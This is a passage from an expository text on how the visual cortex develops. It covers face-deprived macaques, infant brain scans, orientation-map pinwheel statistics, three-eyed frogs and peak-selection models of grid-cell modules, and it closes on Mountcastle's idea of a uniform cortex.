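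These areas require different experiments than the primary areas. Surgeons can remove or replace the input to a primary area, as they did with the ferrets. But a face area gets most of its visual signals from other visual areas, which also supply its neighbors, so a surgeon couldn't remove the input for faces alone. Experimenters can instead keep an animal from seeing faces while leaving the rest of its vision intact.

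### Monkeys raised without faces

In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) established the normal timetable by scanning four macaques repeatedly from one month of age to more than two years. At first, the future face patches responded as strongly to objects as to faces. A stable preference for faces appeared at about 200 days, mainly because the response to objects had declined. After that, each monkey's pattern of patches hardly changed.

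The same laboratory then raised three macaques that saw no faces except in pictures during tests (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017, *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*). Staff wore welders' masks whenever they handled the animals, which they did several times a day. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could hear and smell them. The three macaques also had colorful toys and fur-covered surrogate mothers that moved. The tests took up at most two hours a week and included no faces until the monkeys were 90 days old.

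Four normally raised monkeys each had four or five face patches. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no preference for faces anywhere. To test whether the weak responses formed a stable pattern, the researchers compared maps from different scanning sessions, leaving out any spot that preferred objects. The maps correlated at 0.72 in the normal monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones.

The deprived monkeys did develop areas for hands, bodies and scenes, all in roughly the usual places. Their hand areas were larger than normal, averaging 311 cubic millimeters compared with 202. The hand areas had probably not taken over the region where face patches normally form, because the response to hands peaked deeper in the groove. That region still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

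After about a year, the monkeys joined others and saw faces all day. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) report in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that the monkeys' face areas still never became as strong as those of normal monkeys. This may be because an early period of flexibility had ended, or because the monkeys kept looking at faces less than others do and so still got less of the relevant experience.

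A critic could say that the monkeys were born with a face area and lost it through disuse. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found face patches at birth, or a gene that marks them, and that an inborn area that exists only in animals that see faces would be hard to distinguish from a learned one. This is a good argument against a finished face area at birth, but a weaker one against an inborn bias that needs exposure to faces to develop. The researchers first scanned the deprived monkeys with pictures of faces at 151 to 225 days of age, so a slight early preference could have appeared and faded before then.

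### Looking at faces

Arcaro and colleagues also tracked the monkeys' gaze over 19 images that contained both faces and hands. All four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The researchers concluded that monkeys learn to find faces interesting.

By contrast, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, cite experiments in which human babies and newly hatched chicks preferred faces without any experience of them. They also recorded neurons that responded selectively to faces in chicks that had never seen one. Chicks have no neocortex, so this shows that evolution can produce an inborn face detector, but not that the primate cortex contains one. The monkey results can't settle whether newborn primates prefer faces, because the deprived monkeys saw no test pictures of faces before day 90, and an inborn preference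 could have faded by then.

A newborn's interest in faces might come from the superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex that helps direct the eyes. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* reports that neurons there responded more to faces than to other objects within 50 milliseconds. If the same is true at birth, it could explain why newborns look at faces before they have cortical areas for them. However, the study was in adult macaques, and the response depended on signals from early visual cortex, which is immature in newborns.

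A face area could be learned even if the tendency to look at faces is inborn. That tendency would give every infant a great deal of experience with faces, from which the cortex could develop the area.

### A map of visual space

Experience alone doesn't explain why face areas form in the same place in every monkey. Arcaro and Livingstone think their location comes from a map of visual space that exists before the areas do. In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* (2017), they scanned two macaques at 10 and 18 days old. Film clips produced almost no measurable response in the cortex at that age, so they looked at which regions' activity rose and fell together while the monkeys rested.

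Each of the 16 visual areas examined was most strongly correlated with its counterpart in the opposite hemisphere, which suggests that the areas were already distinct. The correlations also followed the map of visual space. Even the inferotemporal cortex, where the face patches appear months later, already had one part for the center of gaze and another for the periphery.

Neurons in different parts of the map prefer different shapes. Those that serve the center of gaze have smaller receptive fields than those that serve the periphery. Many visual neurons respond more strongly to a contour that fits within their receptive field than to one that extends beyond it. The central part of the map therefore favors small, curved features, which are common in faces, while the peripheral part favors long, straight ones, which are common in buildings and rooms.

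Behavior then adds to this difference. Monkeys look straight at faces, so images of faces often fall on the central part of the map, while scenes fill the whole visual field. Connections that are often active grow stronger, and nearby neurons compete, so neurons that respond to similar things end up in clusters. In this account, the inborn map determines where an area forms and experience determines what it responds to, without any gene for faces or scenes.

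The deprived monkeys fit this account well. Their maps of visual space were normal, correlating at 0.82 with those of the other monkeys, and they lacked an area only for the category they had never seen. Arcaro and Livingstone also cite monkeys that learned as juveniles to tell human symbols apart and developed areas for the symbols in similar places from one animal to the next. People who had played the video game Pokémon intensively as children had regions that responded preferentially to its characters.

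The account is harder to confirm than these examples suggest, because the properties of category areas occur together. Adult face areas respond to curved shapes, animate things, warm colors and the center of the visual field, and any of these preferences could have come first. A more direct test would be to raise monkeys that see faces only at the edge of their visual field. If the map determines where face areas form, theirs should form in the part of the map that represents the periphery.

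### Scanning awake infants

Human infants seem to have category-selective responses earlier than the monkeys did. In *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, Deen, Richardson and colleagues (2017) developed methods for scanning awake babies while they watched faces, scenes and other things. Early studies of this kind found that the regions that respond to faces in adults already responded more to films of faces than to films of scenes in infants. But this preference may not be specific to faces. Faces and scenes differ in many ways, and Livingstone's team had found the same preference in month-old monkeys, even when the faces were blurred into large pixels, which produced about the same response.

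Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, therefore compared faces with bodies and objects as well as scenes. Because babies move, only 33 of the 65 infants with usable data provided enough for the main test. In each of four broad regions, the researchers used part of each baby's data to find the 5 percent of locations that responded most to faces, then measured the responses of those locations in the rest of the data. They split the data because a chance fluctuation in the first part would not reappear in the second.

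Across the 33 infants, all four regions responded most strongly to faces. The regions correspond roughly to the fusiform face area, the occipital face area, part of the superior temporal sulcus and part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in social judgments. In the younger half, aged about two to five months, the fusiform region and the superior temporal sulcus were clearly selective for faces. In the prefrontal region, the difference between faces and objects fell just short of statistical significance, and the occipital face area was not selective.

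The gap between the species is larger than the ages suggest, since a macaque's vision matures roughly four times as fast as a human's. Differences in method may explain some of the gap. Selecting the most responsive 5 percent of a region can reveal a preference too scattered to show up as a patch on a map. The babies also watched films, whereas the timetable for monkeys is based on still pictures. None of the films showed blurred faces, which would have helped rule out a response to simpler features.

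### Scenes before crawling

Adults have at least three scene areas, which help them recognize places and find their way. One theory is that these areas develop through active navigation, once a child can decide where to go. Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, tested this with 32 infants aged two to nine months. All three areas responded more to films of scenes than to other films, even in the 22 infants who could not yet crawl or otherwise get around by themselves.

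To estimate how much passive experience the infants had, the researchers texted 222 caregivers at random times to ask whether the child had just been moving through its surroundings. From the answers, they calculated that an infant of 3.7 months, the average age of the younger half, had spent about 286 waking hours in motion, facing forward for 147 of them.

Passive exposure could have been enough to produce this selectivity. Kamps and colleagues mention an artificial network trained on 200 hours of video from a camera on a child's head, which reached 70 percent of the accuracy of a strong image model. But a young baby's vision is much blurrier than a camera's. They also expected selectivity to increase with age if exposure builds it, and they found no reliable increase, although a small one could easily be missed in such noisy data.

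They also checked whether the scene areas were only passing on responses to simple features. Differences in fine detail, straight edges and motion did not explain the preference for scenes. However, early visual cortex also responded more to scenes, and removing its signal from the analysis weakened the preference in the scene areas. The preference remained significant in the full sample but not in the smaller group for which they had registered their predictions in advance.

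### Categories at two months

The largest of these studies, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), analyzed scans of 101 infants at about two months, 44 at nine months and 17 adults. Everyone saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts. The researchers left out faces; they wanted a broad range of things for which humans are unlikely to have a special mechanism.

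For every pair of pictures, they calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were. This gave them a table of similarities for each region and age group. If two pictures of cats produce similar patterns, and a cat and a fence produce different ones, the region carries information about categories. The tables can also be compared between groups, even though no single location in a baby's brain matches one in an adult's exactly. The correlations with the adults' tables were as follows:

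| Region | At 2 months | At 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ventral visual cortex | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Lateral object areas | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The ventral cortex of two-month-olds already separated categories to some extent, and differences in size, color and shape did not explain the separation. The division between animate and inanimate things was weak at two months, with a score of 0.20, but reached 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The patterns of any two infants were barely alike, and the group structure became visible only when the researchers averaged over thousands of comparisons.

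The late development of the lateral areas is surprising because they come before the far end of the ventral stream in visual processing. They should have matured first if the visual system developed strictly from simple features to complex ones. Poor measurement is unlikely to explain the delay, because the scanner's signal was about as good there as in early visual cortex. The occipital face area, which lies in the same part of the brain, was also not yet selective in Kosakowski's younger infants. But Kamps's team found selectivity in the occipital place area, a lateral scene area, so not every area in the region develops late.

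O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants with AlexNet, an artificial network that recognizes objects in photographs. The infants' patterns resembled those of the trained network more than those of the same network with random weights. This shows that a system can learn such features from images, but not that the infants learned them. The researchers leave open whether the ventral cortex could distinguish the categories from birth or came to do so through two months of seeing.

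### A later date from brain waves

In electrical recordings, distinct responses to faces appear at a later age. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024) tested 45 infants aged 3 to 15 months with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The infants saw about 4.3 pictures per second, and every fifth one came from the same category. If the brain responds differently to that category, the recording contains an extra rhythm at a fifth of the picture rate, or about 0.86 cycles per second.

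At three to four months, the average brain response across 17 infants showed no significant rhythm for faces. Their brains responded at the rate at which the pictures appeared, so they were looking at the screen. A rhythm for faces appeared at four to six months, and rhythms for limbs, corridors and strings of characters appeared at six to eight months.

The two ages reported for face responses may not conflict. Kosakowski's younger group included infants on both sides of four months, so a response that begins at four months could account for much of the group's average. The stimuli also differed: Yan's pictures were gray, still and matched for contrast, and each lasted less than a quarter of a second, while the infants in the scanner watched colored films for many seconds at a time. The EEG results are harder to reconcile with the categories that O'Doherty's team found at two months, although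 that team tested six times as many infants and could measure activity deeper in the brain.

None of these studies can distinguish inborn categories from quickly learned ones, because even the youngest infants had already been seeing for weeks. Yan and colleagues cite head-camera recordings in which faces make up about a quarter of what infants see in their first three months. The infant scans limit how long learning could have taken, but the deprived monkeys remain the better evidence that learning is necessary.

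### Faces by touch and sound

People who have never seen a face can still have a face-selective response in the lateral fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have the fusiform face area. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, people born blind explored 3D-printed faces and other objects with their hands during a scan, and this region responded more strongly to the faces.

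Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) taught people blind from an early age to recognize simple drawings through a device that turns images into sound. Drawings of faces then activated the left fusiform face area more than other shapes did (*Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*). *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution activates regions* reports a similar result after training and suggests that a region's inborn potential for a computation can be reawakened at any age.

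The blind participants and the monkeys lacked different kinds of experience, which could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The blind participants had never seen faces but had presumably touched some, including their own, and had talked about faces all their lives. The monkeys could see but had almost no experience of looking at faces. The results from the blind participants therefore show that a face area can develop without vision, but not whether it can develop without any experience of faces.

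Fusiform responses to touched faces in people born blind are more of a problem for the map account. Arcaro and Livingstone point out that people born blind keep the map of visual space. But a hand moving over a plastic face has no center of gaze, so the map doesn't explain why the signal ends up in the fusiform gyrus. Long-range connections might explain it. If the fusiform region is linked from the start to regions that process shape or social information, signals about faces could reach it through any of the senses. Kamps and colleagues mention evidence that the connections of high-level visual areas may exist at or before birth.

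### An area for reading

Reading allows a cleaner test because evolution did not prepare an area for it. Arcaro and Livingstone cite findings that literate people have an area specialized for text and illiterate people do not, so this specialization comes from experience. Yet the area's location is about as consistent across people as the face area's, so something that existed before a person learned to read must determine where it forms.

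The map of visual space is part of the explanation. Letters are small and finely detailed, so readers have to look straight at them, and text falls on the central part of the map, as faces do. The trained monkeys' symbol areas fit this idea, and infants' responses to characters may too. Yan's team found these responses at six to eight months, years before reading lessons, which suggests that the visual cortex can tell characters from other things before they mean anything to the child.

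But the center of gaze can't be the whole explanation, since it would put words and faces in the same place. The reading area and the main language areas are usually in the left hemisphere. A reader has to connect the shapes of words with their sounds and meanings, so visual cortex with strong links to the language areas would be a natural place for the reading area. Such links may also explain why language activates the left visual cortex of people born blind.

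If connections determine where the reading area forms, small differences between children's connections should predict small differences in its location. Saygin and colleagues (2016) tested this by scanning the same children at age five, before they could read, and again at age eight. They traced bundles of nerve fibers by measuring how water moves in the brain. A child's connections at five predicted where the reading area would be at eight, while the brain's responses to pictures at five did not.

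The connections predict where the reading area will develop, but nobody changed them to test whether they cause it to develop there. They also may not be inborn, since a five-year-old has had years of visual experience and of hearing speech. But they existed before the children learned to read, which is enough to explain how a recent invention can have a regular place in the brain. The reading area develops consistently, but only in people who learn to read.

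### An image network that never saw a face

An artificial network can be deprived of faces as the monkeys were, but without any inherited bias toward them. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the AlexNet design, which is normally trained on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A face-detection program and two human checkers removed every picture that contained the face of a human or another primate, or a drawing or object resembling one. The researchers then trained a new network on the remaining pictures, about 663,000 in 736 categories.

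Each channel in AlexNet's middle layers detects one pattern anywhere in the image. The researchers looked in the last of these layers for channels that responded more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object. They also tested how useful this layer's output was for two tasks by training new final layers on pictures of faces.

| | Trained with faces | Trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels | 4 | 2 |
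| Response to faces divided by response to the next-best category | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Accuracy at recognizing that a picture shows a face | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Stronger response to upright than to inverted faces | Yes | No |

The deprived network had a weaker preference for faces and processed them more like other objects, but its features were slightly better for telling people apart. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the network did not group all faces closely together. A developer who removes a subject from a model's training data therefore can't assume the model will lack the features to learn it quickly later.

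To check that the face channels were not a product of chance, the team trained five more networks without faces, and each had one or two such channels. That is close to what an equal split would give, since the layer has 256 channels and each must respond most to one of the 205 categories in the test, an average of about 1.25 channels per category. The researchers did require a statistically significant lead over the second-best category, and the channels' activity also tracked activity in the face areas of people watching films. Still, one or two channels with a lead of 29 percent are a very modest module.

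The deprivation was also milder than the monkeys'. The checkers removed primate faces but not those of dogs and cats, which are common in the original collection and also have two eyes above a nose and mouth. The comparison network was trained on almost twice as many pictures, from more categories, so faces were not the only difference between the two networks. A closer parallel to the monkey experiment would remove the faces of all animals and give the comparison network the same number of pictures and categories.

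## Orientation maps in the visual cortex: different layouts, similar statistics

Face areas form in nearly the same place in every monkey that has seen faces. The layout of the orientation map inside V1 varies much more. Most mammals that researchers have examined have such a map, but no two animals have the same one. Several statistics of the maps still agree closely, even between species whose lineages separated more than 65 million years ago. These shared statistics may therefore be a result of convergence, with the details of each map left to contingency.

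### Columns and pinwheels

In V1 of a cat or a monkey, neurons stacked vertically through the depth of the cortex prefer about the same orientation and form an orientation column. *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* (Ibbotson and Jung, 2020) reports that these columns are 0.2 to 0.7 mm wide. Preferred orientation changes gradually from one column to the next, and columns for all orientations meet at the pinwheels. Column spacing is the distance between neighboring columns that prefer the same orientation.

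The pattern repeats only roughly. Keil and Wolf (2011) point out in *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture* that the exact local arrangement never recurs, although the pinwheels are not positioned randomly.

Counting pinwheels per square millimeter is a poor way to compare species, because some have a finer pattern than others. Researchers therefore scale the count by the column spacing:

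*pinwheel density* = pinwheels per square millimeter × (column spacing in millimeters)²

Pinwheel density is the average number of pinwheels in a square whose sides are one column spacing long. A map with a spacing of 1 mm and 3.1 pinwheels per square millimeter has a density of 3.1 × 1², or 3.1. A map with a spacing of 0.7 mm and 6.3 pinwheels per square millimeter has a density of 6.3 × 0.7², which is also about 3.1. The second map has about twice as many pinwheels in a given area only because the whole pattern is smaller.

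By this measure, the maps in the rewired ferrets may have been more normal than they looked. Their A1 had about a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimeter as a normal V1, but if its columns were twice as far apart as V1's, the scaled densities would be about equal.

### Similar densities in distant species

*Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex* (Kaschube, Schnabel et al., 2010) compared ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small nocturnal primates). These animals live in different habitats and use their vision differently, but their pinwheel densities were nearly equal and close to π.

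In *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* (2015), Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues reanalyzed these maps and added data from cats. In *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* (2022), Jung, Almasi and colleagues measured maps in wallabies, whose lineage separated from that of the other species about 160 million years ago.

| Animal | Maps | Mean pinwheel density | 95 percent confidence interval |
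|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 82 | 3.14 | 3.06 to 3.23 |
| Ferret raised in the dark | 21 | 3.30 | 3.16 to 3.42 |
| Cat | 13 | 3.24 | 3.06 to 3.42 |
| Tree shrew | 26 | 3.08 | 2.99 to 3.16 |
| Galago | 9 | 3.12 | 2.93 to 3.27 |
| Wallaby | 6 | 2.62 | 2.20 to 3.04 |

The wallaby interval follows from the standard deviation of 0.40 that Jung and colleagues report. They also cite an earlier figure of 3.09 for cats, which lies within the interval in the table.

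The ferrets raised in the dark had no visual experience, though their retinas could still produce spontaneous waves. They developed maps with almost the usual pinwheel density, so an orientation map can form without vision. Their mean density was slightly above π, so vision may still have a small effect on the layout.

Pinwheel density was further from π in wallabies, averaging 2.81 in two maps of the center of the visual field and 2.53 in four maps of the periphery. In the periphery, many columns had merged into long bands for vertical and horizontal edges, with pinwheels only along the sides of the bands. Six maps is a small sample, but the wallaby's density is probably lower than π. Pinwheel density is thus similar across mammals with orientation columns, but it probably doesn't equal π in all of them.

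What we can infer about development from this similarity depends on how many times pinwheels evolved. Schottdorf and colleagues think that they arose separately in carnivores and in the group that includes primates and tree shrews. The last common ancestor of these groups was a small animal with very little neocortex. Keil and Wolf compare it to the tenrec, a living mammal with a visual cortex of 2 square millimeters. A square one column spacing wide covers 0.4 to 1.4 square millimeters, so the ancestor's visual cortex would have had room for only a few such squares. The circuits also differ between species. Neurons in layer 4 are selective for orientation in cats but not in tree shrews.

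Jung and colleagues argue instead that the ancestor of all these mammals probably already had the genes for pinwheels. Shared genes could then explain the similar densities, but those genes would have to act through some process that gives every animal a different map.

### From competition to π

Kaschube and colleagues proposed that this process is self-organization, in which a large pattern forms from interactions between its parts without an overall plan. In their model, each patch of cortex starts with a faint, random orientation preference. Nearby patches pull each other toward the same preference, and patches farther apart suppress each other. As a result, patterns with a certain spacing grow fastest.

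A standard equation for this stage, which Reichl, Heide and colleagues (2012), in *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (II) Numerical Studies*, also use, treats the map as a sum of waves. A wave with spacing Λ has the wave number *k* = 2π/Λ, and its growth rate is

*growth rate* = *r* − (*k*₀² − *k*²)²

where *k*₀ belongs to the favored spacing and *r* is a small positive number. Waves close to the favored spacing grow, and all others fade.

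The equation doesn't favor any one direction among waves with the same spacing. These waves compete, and the outcome depends on how far the suppression reaches. The models that Reichl and colleagues tested produced either stripes without pinwheels or a regular lattice with a pinwheel density of about 3.5 or 5.2. If suppression reaches across several columns, many waves can persist together, and their sum is an irregular map. Chance differences at the start, like the random seed in a training run, determine which waves persist and how they line up.

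The number π comes from the geometry of overlapping waves. A pinwheel center is a point where all the waves cancel, so that no orientation wins. If many waves have random directions and the same spacing, they cancel at an average of *k*²/4π points per unit of area. Putting in *k* = 2π/Λ gives

*pinwheel density* = (*k*²/4π) × Λ² = (4π²/Λ²)/4π × Λ² = π

The spacing drops out, which is why a fine map and a coarse one can have the same density.

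This derivation also shows that a density of π does not prove the model, because any random mixture of waves with a single spacing would have it. But real maps contain a range of spacings, which would raise the density of a random mixture above π. Keil and Wolf add that the pinwheels in real maps are arranged differently from those in random mixtures with the same spatial correlations. The model with long-range suppression also matches these finer statistics, such as the average distance from a pinwheel to its nearest neighbor, which is about 0.36 column spacings.

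Other kinds of self-organization are much worse at reproducing real maps. Keil and Wolf examined a popular model in which the map balances representing every orientation at every point of the visual field against keeping neighboring neurons similar. With the usual settings, the model produced stripes or square lattices. Its maps resembled real ones only at an extreme setting, where long-range suppression dominated.

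The basic ingredients have some experimental support. Medical Xpress (2024) describes research combining theory and experiment, which concluded that early activity patterns in the cortex arise from local activation and lateral suppression. This is evidence for competition in general, but not for the particular range of competition that the model requires.

### The retina as a rival explanation

The map might instead come from the eye. Retinal ganglion cells, which send signals out of the eye, include ON cells, which respond when light increases, and OFF cells, which respond when it decreases. Each type forms a fairly regular grid, or mosaic. A V1 neuron that gets most of its input from one ON cell and a neighboring OFF cell responds best to an edge that runs between them, so the positions of the two cells determine its preferred orientation.

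When two grids that don't quite match overlap, they produce a larger repeating pattern, as two window screens do. Across the retina, the direction from an ON cell to the nearest OFF cell would then change gradually and return to its starting value. V1 would only have to copy this pattern, without any competition between cortical neurons.

Schottdorf and colleagues calculated what the copied map would look like. Perfectly hexagonal mosaics give a pinwheel density of 2√3, or about 3.46, which is above the interval for every species in the table. Real mosaics are less regular, but adding moderate irregularity left the density about the same, and adding more raised it. The most realistic mosaic simulation then available produced maps that looked like random mixtures of waves, and their pinwheel density was too high at every plausible setting.

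This is good evidence that the retina does not determine the final layout by itself. It could still supply the faint initial preferences, which competition in the cortex would then rearrange.

### Rodents without orientation columns

In mice, rats, squirrels and rabbits, many V1 neurons respond selectively to orientation, but neurons with different preferences are mixed together. Neuroscientists call this a salt-and-pepper map. Orientation-selective neurons in cats have similar tuning, so the clearest difference between cats and these animals is how the neurons are arranged.

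Brain size does not explain why some species have orientation columns and others don't. Schmidt and Wolf's *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits* compares the agouti, a very large rodent without the columns, with the mouse lemur, a tiny primate that has them. The mouse lemur and the macaque have the same kind of columns, although Jung and colleagues put the mouse lemur's V1 at 48 square millimeters and the macaque's at 1,181. Another group had suggested that pinwheel density increases with body and brain size. *Response to comment on "universality in the evolution of orientation columns"* (Keil, Kaschube and colleagues, 2012) replied that the team's data, which covered a 40-fold range of body sizes, did not support this.

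The retina may have more to do with whether columns form than with how they are laid out. Jung and colleagues divided the density of ganglion cells at the center of the retina by the density at its edge. Every species with a ratio below 4 had a salt-and-pepper map, and every species with a ratio above 7 had pinwheels. SUNY Optometry's *How brains form visual maps* describes a theory that as an animal's eyes sample visual space more densely, the cortex receives more inputs for each point in the visual field and needs a larger area to accommodate them.

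Ibbotson and Jung had recommended studying the wallaby before anyone had imaged its V1, which made it a useful test. It turned out to have a high ratio, 20, and pinwheels. But all the known species without pinwheels are rodents or rabbits, so their shared ancestry could explain the pattern equally well. Studying a rodent with a high ratio, or a more distantly related species with a low one, would help distinguish the two explanations.

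It is also unclear what the columns are for. *On the dynamics of cortical development* notes that species with little orderly arrangement have no apparent deficit in vision, which has led some researchers to doubt that the arrangement has a function. If it has none, its recurrence in cats, ferrets and primates would reflect how their cortex develops more than anything the animals need.

### Stripes in three-eyed frogs

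Comparisons between species can't show that competition creates a pattern, because species differ in so many ways. Frogs with an extra eye provide more direct evidence. In a normal frog, fibers from each eye run to the opposite half of the tectum, the frog's counterpart of the superior colliculus, so fibers from the two eyes don't share tissue. The normal tectum has no stripes.

In *Eye-specific termination bands in tecta of three-eyed frogs*, Constantine-Paton and Law (1978) transplanted a third eye onto frog embryos. Fibers from the third eye and a normal eye grew into the same half of the tectum, where they formed alternating stripes resembling the left-eye and right-eye stripes in macaque V1.

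Frogs could not have evolved a gene for stripes in this tissue, since their ancestors never had two eyes connected to it in this way. A likely explanation is that two ordinary processes conflict. Chemical cues lead the fibers from each eye to spread over the whole tectum in the same order, while fibers from the same eye, which tend to be active together, stay close to each other. Stripes satisfy both tendencies fairly well. In later experiments, blocking the receptors that help neurons strengthen connections according to their activity blurred the stripes.

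The frogs still needed genes for the chemical cues and for the way neurons adjust their connections. These genes specified how fibers behaved, but the pattern also depended on which fibers met. The result only covers stripes within one map, and competition would have to work differently to produce a few large areas.

### How peak selection works

Khona, Chandra and Fiete developed a theory of how local competition could produce large units in the brain's navigation system. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. They form a few groups, called modules, in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. The spacing between firing places is roughly constant within a module and jumps from one module to the next, but many other properties of the cells change gradually along the axis along which the modules are arranged.

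Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, first simulated a sheet of neurons that inhibit their neighbors. The inhibition produces regularly spaced bumps of activity, which are farther apart when the inhibition reaches farther. When the researchers increased this reach smoothly from one end of the sheet to the other, the spacing also increased smoothly, and no modules formed.

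Next, they added a second local interaction with a somewhat wider reach, *d*, which was the same everywhere. By itself, this interaction favors a series of separate spacings, roughly proportional to *d*, *d*/2, *d*/3 and so on. At each point, the pattern that grows is the one that the two interactions together favor most.

Suppose the second interaction favors spacings of 60, 40 and 30 units. Near one end of the sheet, the graded interaction favors a spacing of 58, so the pattern forms at 60, the closest of the three. A little farther along, the graded interaction favors 53, and the spacing is still 60. Where it favors less than about 50, the spacing switches to 40. The spacing therefore jumps even though the graded interaction changes smoothly. Khona and colleagues call this peak selection, because the gradient selects one of several peaks in a curve that shows how fast each pattern grows.

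The number of modules depends on how many of the favored spacings lie within the range of the gradient. In the simplest case, it is the number of whole numbers *m* that satisfy

*c*/σ_max ≤ *m* ≤ *c*/σ_min

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest reach of the graded interaction, and *c* is proportional to *d*. If *c* is 9 and the reach runs from 6 down to 2, then *m* lies between 1.5 and 4.5. The possible values are 2, 3 and 4, so the sheet has three modules.

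The formula does not include the length of the sheet, so a sheet ten times as long would still have three modules, each about ten times as long, if the gradient had the same values at its two ends. In simulations, sheets of 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 neurons had the same number of modules with the same spacings. Changing the shape of the gradient moved the borders but did not change the number of modules.

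The condition about the ends matters because a gradient that kept the same steepness in a larger brain would cover a wider range of values and could produce more modules. To meet the condition, a developing brain would have to stretch the gradient as it grows, and the FGF8 gradient in mouse embryos seems to stretch to some extent.

If borders depend on concentration thresholds, each additional border needs its own genetic response. With peak selection, a change at one end of the gradient is enough to add modules. In one set of simulations, reducing the smallest reach increased the number of modules from three to five and then to eight, and the original modules kept their spacings.

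### From grid cells to cortical areas

The formulas for the spacing and number of modules follow mathematically from the assumptions, and simulations agree with them. Whether grid cells work this way is an empirical question. If the simplest version of the theory is right, the spacings of neighboring modules should have the ratios of successive whole numbers. Khona and colleagues compared this prediction with earlier recordings from an animal with four known modules:

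| Spacings of neighboring modules | Observed ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 98.4 cm and 65.0 cm | 1.514 | 3/2 = 1.500 |
| 65.0 cm and 48.4 cm | 1.343 | 4/3 = 1.333 |
| 48.4 cm and 38.8 cm | 1.247 | 5/4 = 1.250 |

The match is very close, but the researchers chose the value of one adjustable number, which depends on the shape of the fixed interaction, to fit the data. Three ratios are also a small test. The researchers also report good matches in other animals. The theory's ratios fall, which distinguishes it from the usual description. *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules* gives that description as jumps of a nearly constant ratio.

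The mechanism remains untested, and nobody has identified the fixed interaction in the brain. If it resides in its own type of cell or synapse, switching it off should replace the jumps with a smooth change in spacing. In MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, Khona also predicts that there may be no gene or cell property that jumps at the border between modules. Other mechanisms could also produce modules from a gradient. *Self-organization of modular activity of grid cells* describes an earlier model in which connected neurons with gradually varying properties settle into groups, much as coupled oscillators fall into a common rhythm.

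Khona and colleagues modeled grid modules, which are versions of one circuit at different scales. They did not model areas of the neocortex such as V1 and the motor cortex, which differ in their cell types and connections. A more general form of the theory requires only a set of separate stable states and a gradient that favors each in turn. It could in principle apply to cortical areas, but someone would first have to identify those states.

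The known differences in gene activity neither confirm nor rule out peak selection. Peak selection could have created the fetal border between V1 and V2, which had no counterpart among the progenitors, but thalamic fibers could equally well have done so. Khona and colleagues also allow that differences in gene activity may consolidate modules that have already formed.

### Areas that grow out of V1

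In *Self-organization of cortical areas in the development and evolution of neocortex*, Imam and Finlay (2020) took V1 and its map of visual space as given and used a simulation to test whether the secondary visual areas could form from V1's activity. In the simulation, connections grow from V1 into the surrounding cortex. Connections between neurons that are active together survive, and each patch of cortex can hold only a limited number of connections.

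A series of new maps formed outside V1, each smaller and coarser than the one before. Neighboring maps mirrored each other at their shared border, as real visual areas often do. Imam and Finlay therefore suggest that activity could first lay out a set of orderly maps, which could take on their particular functions later.

Neither theory requires a separate gene for each area. Peak selection needs a gradient across the whole sheet, while Imam and Finlay's model needs one existing area, which genes and thalamic fibers could provide. When Imam and Finlay used measurements ranging from mouse to monkey, V1 gave rise to different numbers of secondary areas. In peak selection, the number of areas stays the same across brain sizes unless the ends of the gradient change.

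Monkeys have more visual areas than mice. This fits Imam and Finlay's model more directly, but it is also consistent with peak selection if the gradient is wider in monkeys. Arcaro and Livingstone found that macaques already have distinct visual areas at 10 days of age, so under either model, any self-organization must happen mostly before birth and depend largely on spontaneous activity.

One way to test the theories could be to shrink V1 early in development without changing the gradients in the rest of the cortex. Removing the eyes of a fetal monkey comes close to this. If V1 gives rise to the secondary areas, a much smaller V1 should change their number or their maps. If a gradient across the sheet determines the secondary areas, their number should stay the same.

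## What corresponds to genes, input and experience in a neural network

If a few gradients and competition between neurons can produce much of the cortical map, cortical tissue may work in much the same way everywhere. Vernon Mountcastle, the neurophysiologist who discovered cortical columns in the 1950s, proposed in 1978 that it does. Most arguments about AI that draw on the cortex start from his idea.

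### One operation for the whole cortex

Vernon Mountcastle wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex" (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*), and he thought the same of the sensory areas. In his view, small modules of cortex process signals in a similar way wherever they are, and an area's connections determine what the processing is for.

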